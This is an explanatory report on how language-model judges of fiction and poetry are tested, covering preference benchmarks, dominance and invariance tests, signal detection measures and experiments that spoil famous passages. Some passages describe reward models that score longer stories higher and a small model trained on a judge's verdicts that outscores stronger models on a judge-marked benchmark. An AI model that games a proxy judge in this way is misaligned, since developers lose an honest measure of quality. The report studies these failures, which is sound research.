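# Signs that a language-model judge of fiction and poetry lacks discernment, whatever its taste

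## What does a language-model judge of fiction and poetry do?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, and that can follow written instructions. A language-model judge is a language model used to grade writing. It takes a story or poem and instructions about what to look for, and returns either a score or a choice between that text and another. Researchers and AI companies rely on these judges because skilled human readers are slow and expensive, and a developer comparing two versions of a writing model may need verdicts on thousands of stories.

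Unlike a mathematics or programming problem, a short story has no answer that a grader can check, and competent readers disagree about which of two good stories is better. So when a judge's verdict seems wrong to a reader, the judge may have a taste that the reader doesn't share, or it may lack discernment, the ability to perceive the features of a text on which any judgement of its merit depends. The usual way of testing judges does not distinguish between these explanations.

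### Scores, choices and rewards

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats every judge as a function that takes an instruction and one or more texts and returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. The instruction usually contains the original writing task, the required form of the verdict and often a rubric (a written list of criteria). Rubrics differ a good deal. One written for *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) names five qualities: imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight. *Literary Language Mashup* (Aleman Manzanarez, Monroy and colleagues, 2026) used fifteen questions modelled on how publishers decide about submissions, so its judges had to consider a story's likely audience as well as its language.

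In scoring, the judge reads one text and gives it a number. Scoring a hundred stories takes a hundred readings, whereas comparing each with every other would take 4,950 comparisons. But an 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning, and the scores tend to bunch at the top. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that gave every machine-written story perfect marks for originality and creativity, although the stories came from different models. Identical marks cannot be used to rank the stories. Human raters in the same work scored them quite differently.

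Pairwise comparison avoids part of the problem by showing the judge two texts and asking which is better. Some researchers have the judge write a short explanation that ends in "A" or "B". Others skip the explanation. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed the two stories with a sentence that stopped just before the letter of the better one, then recorded the probability the model gave to each letter. Judges can favour whichever text comes first (or second), so careful experimenters run each pair in both orders and average the results.

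A reward model is a judge that somebody has trained on human choices. The common design goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry. The model gives each text a number r, and the difference between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person would choose text A over text B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the model gives two texts equal numbers, it predicts a 50% chance that people will choose the first. That chance rises to 73% if the first text leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Training then adjusts the model to shrink a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text people actually chose. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen text leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. The model gets no information about why people chose as they did, so it can lower the penalty by scoring texts higher for any feature that chosen texts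 tend to have, whether or not a critic would count that feature as a merit.

A generative reward model writes a critique before it names the winner. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnGRICH* why this may not remedy a lack of discernment. Developers usually reward such a model for naming the right winner. With only two candidates, it can do that even when its critique is bad, and training then reinforces the bad critique.

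A judge's verdicts are used to rank and train other models. On the Mazur creative-writing leaderboard, several judges apply a rubric of about 18 questions to each story and the average becomes the score, according to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026). *POLARIS* (2026) trained a small model to write long stories, using one judge's verdicts as the reward. Such training can lift a small model above a much stronger one on a benchmark that a model judge also marks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small Llama model trained on a judge's verdicts scored 99.2% on the creative-writing part of one such benchmark, Arena-Hard, against 89.3% for OpenAI's o3.

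### Checking a judge against human choices

Researchers usually validate a judge on pairs of texts for which people have already expressed a preference. They hide the preference from the judge and count how often it picks the text that people preferred. Random guessing would match half the time. Most work on creative writing uses one of two collections of such pairs.

LitBench takes its stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members post stories in reply to prompts and vote for the ones they like. Fein and colleagues kept stories with at least ten votes, paired those that answered the same prompt, and treated the one with more votes as the human choice. The winner had to lead by a clear margin and be the later post, so that more time on display could not explain its lead. The test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards, and the training set has 43,827 older pairs.

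The best untrained judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters on 73% of the test pairs. Agreement was 71% for DeepSeek-R1, 70% for GPT-4.1 and 58% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Bradley–Terry and generative reward models trained on the older pairs both reached 78%. Asking the generative model to reason in writing first lowered its agreement to 72%.

Fein and colleagues got those numbers by trying six prompts and keeping, for each family of models, the one that worked best on a validation sample. With three of the six, the judge's task was to predict which story would get more votes on Reddit, which is different from saying which is better. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new stories for the study, 46 paid readers preferred those the researchers' Bradley–Terry model scored highest to those it scored lowest by only 57% to 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance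 on those stories.

Later results on LitBench are no higher than the original ones. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported scores between 57% and 70% for six openly available reward models, most of them built for general use. Their own best model also scored about 70%, and its large training set included LitBench's older pairs.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench differently, to isolate taste. Twenty language models wrote responses to prompts in 51 categories, from poems and fairy tales to product manuals, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistency or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point and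 the lengths did not differ too much. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

Agreement fell sharply, to an average over the two languages of 53.9% for fourteen untrained judges and 52.7% for four reward models that output a bare score. Individual results varied widely. In English, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, but OpenAI's o3 reached only 48.1%. A generative reward model called RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B attracted attention with a score of 81.8%, from which Ying and colleagues inferred that judging taste takes explicit reasoning.

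That inference looks weak. The two other generative models in the comparison scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports only 59.8% for the model that had scored 81.8%, and 63.2% for the best model in its own comparison. The original results table also has identical English figures, genre by genre, for two unrelated reward models, presumably because of a copying error. The 81.8% is weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

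Newer judges have not done much better. Chen and colleagues tested several on a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench in June 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi-K2.6 55.9% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The best score, 63.9%, came from Qwen3-32B, an older and smaller model. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but did not usefully improve the others. *StoryAlign* (2026), which uses a separate set of story preferences, also finds that reward models match human readers poorly and often favour machine-written stories. Models released since then may do better.

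### What a disagreement leaves open

Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with Reddit's voters on 73% of the LitBench pairs. A judge could get that score by perceiving everything in every story but having different preferences from the voters on 27% of pairs. A judge with the same taste as the voters could also get it by telling the stories apart on only 46% of pairs and guessing on the other 54%, because half of the guesses would be right (46 + 27 = 73). The accuracy figure alone therefore can't distinguish a judge with different taste from one that lacks discernment.

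High agreement is no safer as a sign of discernment. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their pairs for length, the longer story won in 65% of cases. A rule that always picks the longer story would have scored 65% without reading the stories, which is more than GPT-4.1 mini scored on the balanced set. The researchers caught this shortcut, and a reward model they trained without the correction strongly preferred longer stories, but shortcuts that nobody has thought of stay in the data. Written explanations do not rule them out either. When Li and colleagues examined cases of general assistance in which their models had picked the right answer, they classed between 17% and 26% of the critiques as unreliable, depending on how they had trained the model.

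Very low agreement with annotators can even be evidence that a judge is not blind to differences between texts, since a judge that could not tell them apart would agree about 50% of the time. On English scripts in WritingPreferenceBench, thirteen of the fourteen untrained judges fell below 50%, and three of them agreed with the annotators only 17.4% of the time. These judges were responding to something in the scripts and valuing it the opposite way from the annotators. The percentages cannot show whether it was a literary quality or something as crude as length, and they appear to be based on only 23 pairs.

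Human choices are also an uncertain standard for a judge. Votes on a forum reflect who reads it and what is fun to read there, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. Experts often disagree too. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists kappa values from 0.27 to 0.48 for agreement among experts who applied pass-or-fail tests of craft to 48 stories, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Tailoring a judge to one reader helps only so much. In *PREFINE* (2025), the best of several judges designed or prompted to follow a particular reader's preferences predicted that reader's choices 63% of the time. If people differ this much, no judge can match everyone, and failing to match a given group is not in itself a fault.

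It helps to look at what a disagreement is about. Take two invented passages on the same event.

> Ruth sold the boat on a Tuesday. The man asked whether it leaked. "Only in water," she said, which was her father's joke, and the man laughed, and she had to go and look for the key.

> All that spring the boat had lain on its side in the nettles like an animal that has decided not to get up, and when the man came with his trailer Ruth found that she was apologising to it, under her breath, in her father's voice, for the nettles, for the weather, for the price.

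One good reader prefers the short version because it conveys the grief through the errand to find the key and leaves the reader to notice it. This reader thinks the long version explains too much and relies too heavily on its simile. Another good reader finds the short version's restraint mannered and familiar, and loves how the long sentence keeps adding one more thing to apologise for. Both can point to the words that matter, and both could fairly describe what the other likes. Which version a judge prefers therefore doesn't show whether it has discernment.

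Now change a few words in the short version.

> Ruth sold the boat on a Tuesday. The man asked what it cost. "Only in water," she said, which was her father's joke, and the man laughed, and she had to go and look for the key.

The new version is still grammatical, just as dry and almost the same length, but the joke is gone because "Only in water" no longer answers the question. The man now laughs at nothing, and the father's remark, which carried the feeling of the passage, no longer means anything. The change takes something away from readers who love spare prose without giving anything to those who love rich prose. Anyone defending the new version as absurdism would have to explain what the absurdity does in an otherwise plain passage.

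A judge that ranked this version above the original, and praised its humour, would seem not to have understood the sentence. Its verdict would be close to a taste-independent error, one that no defensible taste would support. WritingPreferenceBench removes many faulty texts before judging starts, so it offers few chances to catch such an error. LitBench may offer some, scattered among thousands of pairs whose two texts differ in every respect. In either collection, preferring the version with the broken joke would lower a judge's score by one pair, the same as siding with the minority on the nettles.

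## What makes an error a failure whatever taste one holds?

Readers who love spare prose and readers who love rich prose would reject the broken joke about the boat for the same reason, so it is a promising test. Let T be the set of defensible tastes, where each taste ranks all texts and may place some level with each other. A taste contradicts a verdict on two texts if it ranks them differently. For example, a taste that places A and B level contradicts the verdict "A is better than B". A verdict is a taste-independent error if every taste in T contradicts it. If at least one taste in T agrees with the verdict, it is not a taste-independent error, even if 99 readers in 100 disagree with it.

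### Three tests and four signs

In a dominance test, the experimenter builds a pair in which one text is worse than the other under every taste in T. The worse text is usually a spoiled version, a deliberately damaged copy of the other. Preferring it is an error, and so is calling the two equal. If the damage makes no difference under some tastes, only preferring the spoiled version is an error. Equal scores may not mean that the judge considers the texts equal, since a judge that marks out of ten may rate the original half a point higher and round both scores to 8.

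An invariance test changes something that is irrelevant to a text's merit under every taste, such as the order of two stories in the prompt. Suppose a judge prefers story A when A comes first and story B when B comes first. Either verdict could be right, since some good readers prefer A and others B, but no single taste supports both. The definition must therefore also count a set of verdicts as a taste-independent error if no single taste in T supports them all. The exception is a taste that ranks A and B exactly equal, since a judge that must pick a winner may then pick either, but allowing the judge to declare a tie removes this exception.

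In a fact test, the judge answers a question about the text that doesn't depend on its merit, such as whether a story's last paragraph is copied word for word from Chekhov. A judge that gets this wrong has shown a lapse of discernment. The error doesn't by itself make its verdict on the story wrong, because a defensible taste can admire borrowing, as in the cento, a poem made entirely of other poets' lines.

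The four warning signs that concern this report's subject fall under these tests as follows.

| Sign | Test | Where taste can still enter |
|---|---|---|
| A spoiled version scores level with its original or above it | Dominance | The damage may create an effect that some readers value |
| Ornate nonsense scores well | Dominance, if the comparison text is equally ornate and makes sense | Some readers love ornament, and some love deliberate nonsense |
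| The judge misses copying or cliché | Fact for copying, partly fact for cliché | Borrowed or stock phrases may serve a purpose |
| The verdict changes when only the presentation has changed | Invariance | Some of the presentation may belong to the work, as line breaks do in a poem |

A love of ornament is hard to count as a failure because it is a taste. "Simplicity is affected by one; ornament by another," wrote the philosopher David Hume in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), and he thought such preferences innocent and beyond dispute. To test whether a judge that likes ornate prose also understands it, an experimenter has to keep the ornament and remove the sense. The long passage about the boat, for example, might be altered so that Ruth found that she was apologising to the weather, under the price, in the nettles' voice, for her father. A judge that liked this as much as the original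 would be responding to the sound of literary prose, unless it enjoyed the passage as nonsense verse, which the experimenter would have to rule out. Hume also describes a florid beauty that pleases at first but soon palls, which would make some love of ornament a sign of inexperience. That may be true of many readers, but others return to ornate writers all their lives.

Cliché is only partly a matter of fact. A judge that calls "her heart skipped a beat" fresh has made a factual mistake, because the phrase is common, as anyone can confirm by counting its uses in a large collection of novels. But a common phrase doesn't necessarily harm a particular story, since it may be just what a certain character would say.

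### The key in the barrel

The oldest model of such a test is a story about wine that Hume takes from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that good judgement of wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once tasted wine from a barrel. One said it was good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other also liked it but noticed iron. Everyone laughed at them, but when somebody emptied the barrel, they found an old key tied to a leather thong at the bottom.

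The key proves that each man had tasted something really in the wine that the mockers had missed. It doesn't prove that leather spoils wine, since a drinker who liked the flavour could accept the discovery and still like it. It also doesn't show that the kinsmen were perfect tasters, because each failed to mention what the other noticed. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as delicate if the barrel had stayed full, though they would have found it harder to convince anyone.

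In Hume's anecdote about two wine tasters, a key on a leather thong, found at the bottom of the barrel, shows that they were right to taste iron and leather. A work of fiction contains no such proof, so Hume relies instead on general rules of composition, drawn from works that have pleased readers in many countries and ages. An experimenter who spoils a text on purpose has more direct evidence of a flaw, having put it there and knowing where it is.

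Hume also thought that a mixture of small ingredients tests a palate better than strong flavours do. In a dominance test, shuffling every sentence of a story produces a version that hardly anyone would prefer, whatever their taste, but a judge needs little discernment to notice the damage. Replacing one exact verb with a near synonym takes fine discernment to notice, but some good reader may prefer the new verb. The most useful changes are therefore small ones with large consequences, like the three words that ruin Ruth's joke.

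### Discernment and severity

A drinker who complained of leather in every wine would also have seemed discerning when the barrel turned out to contain a key on a leather thong. In the same way, a judge that finds fault with everything will find fault with every damaged text. To distinguish discernment from severity, the experimenter has to show the judge undamaged texts as well.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how psychologists do this. Suppose a judge reads originals and spoiled versions one at a time and says whether each is flawed. The hit rate H is the share of spoiled versions it calls flawed. The false-alarm rate F is the share of originals it calls flawed. Two formulas then separate the judge's sensitivity, d′, from its bias, c:

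d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell spoiled texts from originals. A negative c means it leans towards calling texts flawed, and a positive c towards letting them pass.

A judge that calls 80% of spoiled texts and 70% of originals flawed has a d′ of 0.84 − 0.52, or about 0.32. One that calls 80% of spoiled texts and 20% of originals flawed has a d′ of about 1.68. Both catch the same share of spoiled texts, but the first does so mainly by being severe. Under the usual assumptions, these d′ values imply that if each judge had to choose between an original and its spoiled version side by side, the first would pick the original about 59% of the time and the second about 88%. A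 lenient judge that calls 30% of spoiled texts and 20% of originals flawed would write very different reviews from the severe judge but have the same d′, 0.32.

A judge that calls an original flawed may be right, since published stories have faults too. The false-alarm rate is therefore a baseline here, and d′ measures how far the planted damage moves the judge beyond it.

Differences in severity can be mistaken for differences in perception among people too. By 1949 radiologists had found that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this was partly because some doctors required more evidence than others before reporting disease.

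Language models show the same mixture. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested model judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge exactly at those two limits would flag 25% of the bad feedback and 4% of the good, which gives a d′ of about 1.08. That judge would be very lenient but still more discerning than the severe judge that catches 80% of spoiled texts.

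Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a similar contrast when they tested whether models know when to use a software tool. Two models had almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, after balancing cases that needed the tool against cases that didn't. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, including in many cases where it shouldn't have. Adjusting models' internal activations or training them further could also make them more likely to use the tool without significantly changing their sensitivity. If literary judges behave in the same way, telling a judge to be harsh may make it catch more spoiled texts without changing its discernment.

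The formula for d′ assumes that the judge's impressions of how flawed the texts are follow a bell curve in each group, with the same spread in both. If the spreads differ, a change in severity alone can change d′. If a judge never calls an original flawed, its false-alarm rate is 0 and z is minus infinity, so researchers usually adjust such rates slightly before calculating d′. Pairwise comparison avoids the question of severity because the judge has to pick one text, but the results are biased if the judge favours the first or second position.

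### Checking a program when nobody knows the answer

Spoiling a text and reordering a prompt are examples of a kind of check that software engineers devised for programs whose answers they cannot verify. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. On a large map, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal that from y to x. A tester can run the program again with the ends swapped, and if the two distances differ, the program has a fault. The tester can also pick a point along the route and check that the distances the program finds to and from it add up to the original total.

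Swapping the start and destination is a valid test only on a map without one-way streets, because one-way streets can make the journey back longer. Every metamorphic test depends on a similar claim about its subject matter, and a failure shows an error only if that claim is true.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language software, with a scheme close to the one used here. It used simple cases with known answers and two kinds of test that need no answer key. In invariance tests, a change to the text should leave the answer the same, and in directional tests, it should move the answer in a known direction. One directional test added insults such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and checked whether programs that rate the tone of a text rated the tweets as more positive. Google's program did so in 34.6% of cases. A version of the language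 model BERT that had scored 92.7% on a standard accuracy test misread 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the logic in general form. Let f be the model and x₁, x₂ and so on its inputs. A consistency rule has two parts, P and Q:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold

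A consistency rule specifies how the right answers must be related when the inputs are related in a given way. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model breaks this rule, at least one of its two answers is wrong, although the rule doesn't show which.

The researchers found violations even in a chess program far stronger than any human player. Rotating a board without pawns or castling rights cannot change who is winning, but in rare cases it drastically changed the program's estimate. They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo in law, where people dispute the right answer, using bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the criminal record worse and changed nothing else. This is a dominance test, because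 a more serious record is no reason to grant bail, however lenient one thinks a court should be.

Fluri and colleagues assume that a right answer exists even though nobody knows it. Literature may not have one, but the argument still works if "the right answers satisfy Q" is replaced with "every taste in T satisfies Q", where Q is a rule and T is the set of defensible tastes. If a judge's verdicts violate Q, no single defensible taste could have produced them all, whether or not the judge is wrong about some true order of merit.

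A model may also break a rule by chance, since it may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Fluri and colleagues therefore asked their models each forecasting question four times in identical words. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the serious violations they had found with paraphrased questions. A test of a literary judge also needs to repeat identical questions, to estimate how many violations are due to chance.

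Passing such a test proves little, because a judge that always chooses the first text will give the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that such a judge would score perfectly for repeatability and be as biased by position as a judge can be. Improvement on one check also doesn't always carry over to another. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

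Failing a test shows a fault in the judge only if the test is sound, and *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) concludes that some false alarms are unavoidable. One cause is that a change can be irrelevant to one criterion and central to another. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, note that formatting may not matter when judging factual faithfulness but does matter when judging professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage.

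Their system uses a language model to devise tests for a particular judge, then checks each test in three steps. The planned change must suit the judge's criterion, the altered text must contain the change, and the expected effect on the score must apply to that text. Only about 57% of the potential test cases passed all three. When the plan was suitable, the most common failure was that the altered text did not contain the change. A model asked to "remove the irony" from a story is likely to fail in the same way.

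Tests tailored to a criterion seem to track something real. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked eleven models by how often they passed tailored tests of faithfulness, and the order closely matched an independent ranking based on human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The correlation for an existing set of general-purpose tests was 0.10. But faithfulness to a source is easier to state as a criterion than literary merit, and GPT-5.2, not people, decided which tests were valid. A model couldn't reliably validate a test built on a ruined joke if it couldn't tell that the joke no longer worked.

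### Could someone simply prefer the spoiled text?

The main objection to all this concerns the set T. It runs as follows:

1. A verdict is a taste-independent error only if every defensible taste contradicts it.
2. So somebody has to decide which tastes are defensible.
3. Any rule for deciding already favours some tastes over others.
4. For any spoiled text, there could be a reader who prefers it and can say why.
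5. The examiner can admit that reader's taste, and then there is no error. Or the examiner can exclude it, and then "error" only means disagreement with the examiner.

If the objector is entirely right, T contains every possible ranking of texts. Dominance tests then cannot show that any judge has failed, because some ranking places any given spoiled version above its original. But a judge that reverses a clear preference when two stories swap positions still matches no ranking, since a story's position in a prompt is not part of the story. The objection doesn't affect questions of fact either. It undermines dominance tests and those invariance tests that alter the text itself, for example by paraphrasing a sentence or renaming a character.

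Hume's answer to the third premise was that we can recognise good critics without first agreeing on which works are good. He said a good critic has good sense, delicacy, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and that whether a person has these qualities is a question of fact. The joint verdict of such critics sets the standard. It is plausible that practice and comparison are questions of fact, since anyone can find out how much poetry a person has read. Delicacy is harder to establish. Without independent proof, like the key in the barrel that vindicated the wine tasters in Hume's story, the natural evidence that critics have delicacy is that they admire the right books, which assumes we already agree on which books are good.

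Another way to fill T is to look at how people actually read. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, object to treating differences between readers as noise around one true score. They took judgements by 101 people from five collections, containing 1,471 stories in all, and modelled each reader's preferences separately using 17 measurable features of the texts. The readers fell into two broad groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about the development of themes, rhetorical variety and how feeling changes over a story. On this view, variation among readers shows which tastes exist.

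Averaging readers' preferences can destroy information about how each reader ranks the stories. Suppose three readers rank three stories, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A judge that matched the majority on every pair would have circular preferences, which no reader holds and no ranking can represent.

The simplest form of the model used by Marco and colleagues also shows what a dominance test requires. In it, a reader's liking for a text is the sum of the text's features, each multiplied by a weight that is never negative. If a spoiled version is lower on one feature and no higher on any other, every reader who gives that feature some weight must rank it below the original, whatever the other weights are. But for many features, such as sentence length, neither more nor less is better. And when the researchers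 fitted models to real readers, one that let features interact predicted choices better than a simple sum. Damage that lowers coherence may also increase a sense of dread, and some readers may prefer the result.

A list of real readers doesn't settle who belongs in T either, because someone who clicks through a survey at random also produces a ranking. Hume separates differences in taste that come from prejudice or lack of practice from those that come from temperament and age, such as loving Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. A defensible taste has to be stable and come with reasons, and an examiner can check both without sharing the taste.

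This also weakens the fourth premise. A reader who prefers the broken version of Ruth's joke because it is absurd should like other broken jokes in plain stories. A judge with that taste would consistently prefer spoiled versions of this kind, so its d′ would be well below zero. A judge that prefers them about half the time shows no such taste, though its rankings alone can't rule out that it perceives the damage and doesn't care. Experimenters can also ask whether any practised reader defends the spoiled text. If people who disagree about nearly everything else all reject it, the possibility that someone might defend it is a weak objection.

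Another reply drops T and holds the judge to its own criteria. Hume recommends this for silencing a bad critic. His method is to get the critic to accept a principle, illustrate it with examples where the critic's own taste confirms it, and then prove that it applies to the case where he felt nothing. The critic must then conclude that the fault lies in himself. With a model, the examiner would first ask what it values in comic dialogue. If it answers that a punchline should depend on the line before it, and applies this correctly to a few clear cases, the examiner can show it both versions of the joke. If it then prefers the broken one for its humour, it has contradicted its own principle.

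The reply works best against a judge whose stated criteria are specific. Hume observed that everyone praises elegance and blames affectation, but people disagree about which books are elegant. Criteria such as "energy" or "insight" are just as open to interpretation, so a judge could always credit the broken version with more energy. With several criteria, it can also justify its verdict by claiming that a gain on one outweighed a loss on another, unless the examiner has made sure that there was no gain. And a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict, in which case the contradiction may show only that its explanation is inaccurate.

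A judge can also be consistent without understanding what it reads. If its only criterion were that longer stories are better, it could rank strictly by length and never contradict itself. It would give the two versions of Ruth's joke almost the same score, and by its own criterion this would not be a mistake. To find out whether it had understood either version, an examiner would have to ask a question of fact, such as whether "Only in water" answers what the man asked.

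## Do judges rank a spoiled text below its original?

Whether language-model judges mark down a spoiled text depends a lot on how the experimenter spoiled it. They usually do when the text is badly damaged, but results for subtler damage are mixed. Judges barely react to some changes, and it is often unclear whether they missed a flaw or reasonably decided that the change does little harm.

### Making a text worse on purpose

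Researchers were damaging stories to study evaluation before it was common to ask a chatbot for a verdict. In *DELTASCORE*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) used nine kinds of damage, from swapped letters and shuffled words to antonyms and a blander plot. They used the damage to score the stories, not to test a judge. Each story's score was how much the damage lowered its probability under a language model, on the theory that damage hurts a good story more than a bad one. Shuffling all the words worked about as well as any other kind of damage, whichever quality they wanted to measure. They suspected that shuffling mainly corrected for story length and rare words.

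One of their examples shows how hard it is to know whether a change makes a text worse. In the original, the narrator goes to a lake, casts a line and catches "several worms". To make this less logical, ChatGPT moved the trip to the moon, where the narrator catches "several stars". The new version is worse as a report of a fishing trip, but many readers would prefer it, so a judge's preference for it would be a matter of taste rather than an error.

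The same doubt affects every common kind of damage. Flattening the rhythm usually means cutting long sentences into short, even ones. The short passage about Ruth's boat would then end like this:

> "Only in water," she said. It was her father's joke. The man laughed. She had to go and look for the key.

The original runs from the joke to the key in one sentence, as if Ruth were trying to get out of the room. The flattened version loses that effect, but a reader who likes clipped prose might prefer it. Removing imagery is an even riskier way to spoil a text, because a reader who found the long passage about the boat overwritten might like it better without the simile of the animal that has decided not to get up.

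A generic rewrite replaces the writer's voice with neutral summary, such as "Ruth sold the boat and found it sadder than she had expected." Probably no reader would prefer it. But the rewrite also drops the joke and the key, so a judge might score it low for the missing events rather than the missing voice.

In verse, one extra syllable can break the metre, as when "parting" becomes "departing" in Thomas Gray's line "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day". But poets also add syllables deliberately. *Deep-speare* (2018) reports that a professor of English literature rated a program's quatrains above those of human poets for metre and rhyme but below them for emotion and readability, and it notes that real poets regularly break the rules for effect. An extra syllable is clearly damage only where the surrounding lines are regular and the irregularity adds nothing to the sense.

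Even a contradiction in the plot may not make a story worse. Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in two places, and few readers think less of the Sherlock Holmes stories for it. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduces an automatic checker that counts every contradiction as an error, but the paper acknowledges that some are intentional, for example when a writer withholds information for a surprise ending.

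So before a dominance test, practised readers with different tastes should check each pair without knowing which text is the original. Researchers often check much less. For about 30,000 training pairs in *StoryAlign*, the researchers had a model rewrite human stories, for instance with a new ending, and treated each rewrite as the worse text. They checked that assumption on 20 samples.

### Five famous passages

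Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, ran a direct test on passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. Moëll made six spoiled versions of each passage by hand. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, then scored all 35 texts out of ten in five separate runs, reading each text on its own.

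Three of the spoiled versions of the opening of *Beloved* compare with the original as follows, sentence by sentence.

| Original | Plainer vocabulary | Generic voice | All damage combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "124 was spiteful." | "124 was mean." | "The house at 124 was haunted." | "The house was bad." |
| "Full of a baby's venom." | "Full of a baby's anger." | "It had a malevolent presence." | "It had bad feelings." |
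| "The women in the house knew it and so did the children" | "The women in the house knew it" | "The women and children who lived there knew about it" | "The women knew. The children knew too" |

Moëll also ran the test once with QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. These are the average point losses compared with the undamaged originals.

| Damage | What changed | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
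| Vocabulary | Common synonyms replaced less common words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | Metaphors and sensory details removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | Varied sentences broken into short, uniform ones | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | Passage rewritten in neutral prose | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure | Complex sentences simplified and fragmented | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| Combined | All of the above | 5.64 | 3.80 |

QwQ's figure for voice covers only four passages, because one request failed.

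DeepSeek R1 clearly passes the coarse test. It gave the originals 9 or 10 and the versions with all the damage combined between 2 and 5. The penalties also varied among the five authors. Flattening the rhythm lowered Fitzgerald's score by 5.4 points and Morrison's by 0.2, which makes sense because the opening of *Beloved* already uses short sentences. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4. A judge that merely penalized short sentences or plain prose would probably have lowered the scores more uniformly.

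The model lowered its scores by an average of only 0.41 points when the vocabulary was changed. Its scores for the same undamaged text typically varied by about a third of a point over five readings, so a drop that small is hard to distinguish from chance in any single reading. In Moëll's initial run, the scores did not drop at all. The average also doesn't show how often the model gave the spoiled version and the original the same score. For example, it could reflect a one-point drop in 41% of readings and a tie in the rest.

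That doesn't make the judge wrong, because plainer words aren't worse to every reader's taste. "124 was mean" is blunter than Morrison's sentence and sounds like something a child in that house might say, and a good reader could like it. Replacing "venom" with "anger" does seem a loss, since "venom" makes the baby poisonous. The vocabulary version also leaves out the children, so it tests more than vocabulary, although that omission should have made the loss larger.

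The judge's own criteria provide a better case against it. DeepSeek R1's written reasoning often praised good texts for their precise vocabulary, yet making the vocabulary less precise lowered its scores by less than half a point. Either it cannot detect the precision it praises, or the praise had little to do with the score. The small deduction for lost imagery is also suspicious. Many good readers want less imagery, but most who would give Woolf or García Márquez nine out of ten would clearly notice if most of it disappeared.

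The experiment used only five passages, each read five times, but Moëll's statistics treat the 25 resulting score losses for each kind of damage as separate pieces of evidence. The repeated readings show that the judge is fairly steady, but not that it would react the same way to a sixth author. The changes to rhythm and structure also overlap, since both break up long sentences. This may be one reason why the separate losses add up to 8.1 points while the combined damage lowered the score by only 5.6. Moëll's explanation is that a score can fall only so far before it reaches the bottom of the scale.

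### Did the judge know the book?

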